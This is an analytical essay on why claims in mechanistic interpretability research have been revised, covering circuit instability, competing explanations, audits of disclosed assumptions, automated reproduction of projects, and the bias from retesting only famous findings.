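Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the gradient estimates, the variation often exceeded the average. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 on resampled data before calling a circuit stable. They add that unstable results do not prove that several circuits are equally good, since better estimates might reduce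 the instability.

Resampling would therefore have exposed fragile circuits, but it would not have settled disputes in which two explanations fit the same evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how common such competing explanations can be in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced this behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's neurons, all with perfect scores under intervention.

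A stricter threshold cannot separate explanations that all score 100 percent. The number of such explanations grew with the size of the hidden layers but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, so there may be fewer competing explanations in models that perform many tasks. Nobody can list every candidate explanation in a large model to check this.

A different experiment can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit the existing results equally well. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A, with B fixed at 0, always gives the right answer, and so does a circuit containing only B. But if a researcher sets B to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1 and the circuit with only A outputs 0, so that circuit is incomplete.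 To run this test, the researcher has to know which unit to change, and in a large network that is often an unsolved problem. In such cases the check was missing because someone still had to invent the experiment, though its absence is easy to mistake for carelessness afterwards.

### What ten papers disclosed

In their audit of disclosed assumptions, Lin and Liu coded each of the ten papers on four dimensions.

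| Dimension | What it codes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the abstract makes a causal claim and gives a basis for it | 0 with a basis, 2 without one, 8 only implying a causal claim |
| B | Whether the main text states the assumptions behind the claim | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| C | Whether the paper includes a test that could prove the claim wrong | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no |
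| D | Whether a score such as faithfulness stands in for stated assumptions | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The two papers that clearly distinguished scores from assumptions were both critiques of methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on subspace patching. Lin and Liu infer that researchers make this distinction mainly when their paper is about it.

They chose the ten papers by hand, and only one person coded them. In their larger audit of 30 papers, the two coders often disagreed. Between 19 and 26 of those papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the disagreements were resolved.

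The audit supports the premise that authors claimed more than they had shown, as does Joshi and colleagues' finding that about half of 186 claims could be read too strongly. But the audit is weak evidence about what caused the revisions. Every paper in the sample, including the critical ones, lacked a section on assumptions, so this omission cannot explain why some claims failed and others held up. Whether a paper discloses its assumptions also doesn't settle whether it is rigorous, because it can list them and still be wrong, or omit them and be right.

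### Rerunning the research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that evaluates interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading their reports. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 projects and had human experts assess the same projects with the same checklists.

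The system's answers matched the experts' on more than 80 percent of checklist items. The experts found 87 problems. The system found 67 of those and reported another 51 that the experts had missed. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project, while the system usually finished within about an hour, so this kind of checking is becoming practical.

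Of the 30 projects, 93 percent failed at least one reproducibility check and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check. These are not failure rates for published research, because AI agents produced 20 of the projects and humans only ten. A project also counted as failing if it missed a single item in any of three runs, and only one expert assessed each project.

The problems also mostly differed from those behind the famous revisions. Typical failures were missing packages, code that did not run and results without significance tests. Only 10 percent of projects failed a check on whether their findings extended to new cases, although Bai and colleagues say some of these checks were shallow. Later researchers could usually reproduce the measurements behind the revised claims, but they disagreed about what the measurements meant or found that the result did not hold under other conditions.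 Better code and documentation would have made those disputes easier to investigate but would not have prevented most of them.

### Famous claims get the most tests

Well-known claims about freely available models attract follow-up studies, each of which could find a fault, while obscure claims may never be tested again. Lan and colleagues add that researchers gain little prestige from checking other people's work, and that replications and negative results often end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Successful checks can be especially hard to find. For example, Lawrence Chan's report that an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well under causal scrubbing appears in a reply to a colleague's review of the method.

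Nobody has counted how many claims survived retesting, which matters for the reason this example shows. Suppose a field has made 100 claims, ten of them famous. Researchers retest all ten famous claims and revise six, then retest five of the others and revise one. They have revised seven of the 15 claims they tested, but 85 remain untested, so the share of all 100 that needs revising could be anything from 7 to 92 percent.

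Selecting famous claims could bias the evidence in either direction. They may be less reliable than average, because surprising results attract attention, or more reliable, because they come from experienced teams. To test whether loose standards lead to revisions, researchers would have to draw claims at random, record which checks the authors ran, retest every claim and compare the results.

A list of failures can mislead if it leaves out the successes. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) states that "none have stood the test of time" among the field's exciting findings, and supports this with five examples chosen because they disappointed. Several findings have held up, including the board representation in the Othello network trained on random games and the roles of the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small. The commentary also recommends moving resources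 to other approaches, including one its author works on.

Corrections can also be wrong, so they need the same checking as the papers they criticise. Stander and colleagues' interventions seemed to confirm that networks use cosets, until Wu and colleagues got the same results in networks that could not be using them. Lin and Liu's audit also contains factual errors. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26, and that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, when they studied a one-layer transformer. They also criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only later. None of these errors changes the audit's counts.

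### Weak evidence or ordinary progress

The case for blaming weak evidence is strongest where researchers repeated a known mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a false meaning, yet two years later OpenAI's automated scores still relied heavily on such examples. Bricken and colleagues tested their autoencoders against a network with shuffled weights in 2023, but many later studies used fewer controls. If researchers had been steadily learning from earlier errors, these checks should have become routine.

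Some researchers blame the revisions on immature methods rather than lax standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are ordinary statistical precautions that researchers have introduced one method at a time. The paper accepts less rigour in exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, as long as the results are not presented as tested.

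Lan and colleagues say their call for auditing is not a criticism of the field, because a new field benefits from starting "free-form and flexible" when nobody yet knows what good practice is. They think researchers now have enough experience to agree on minimal guidelines, which should stay open to revision so they do not discourage new methods.

Much of the correction has also come from people who made the original claims. Neel Nanda helped write the first detailed account of how a model does modular addition, and later co-wrote critiques of subspace patching and sparse autoencoders. Arthur Conmy and Nick Cammarata have helped revise their own earlier findings too. Researchers in a healthy field should correct their own work, but relying on them to do so means that much of the checking has depended on a small group of people.

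Some disputes are about the purpose of an explanation. In Méloux and colleagues' interpretation of the argument over subspace patching, one side may accept an explanation that lets researchers predict and control a model, even if it misdescribes the normal mechanism. A standard can be adequate for prediction and control but too loose for describing that mechanism.

The youth of mechanistic interpretability is not a sufficient excuse for its revised claims. Psychology was an established science when many of its findings failed to replicate, and psychologists responded by using larger samples and registering their plans before collecting data. Lin and Liu point to econometrics, where disputes about cause and effect continue but authors have to state their assumptions.

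Loose standards better explain the revisions where the missing check was already known, easy to run and decisive, such as testing neuron labels on a second dataset. They explain much less where no one had yet proposed the rival explanation, as with the vector sets behind the permutation circuits. Stricter standards would probably have prevented some of the revisions, but no one has the data to estimate what share.
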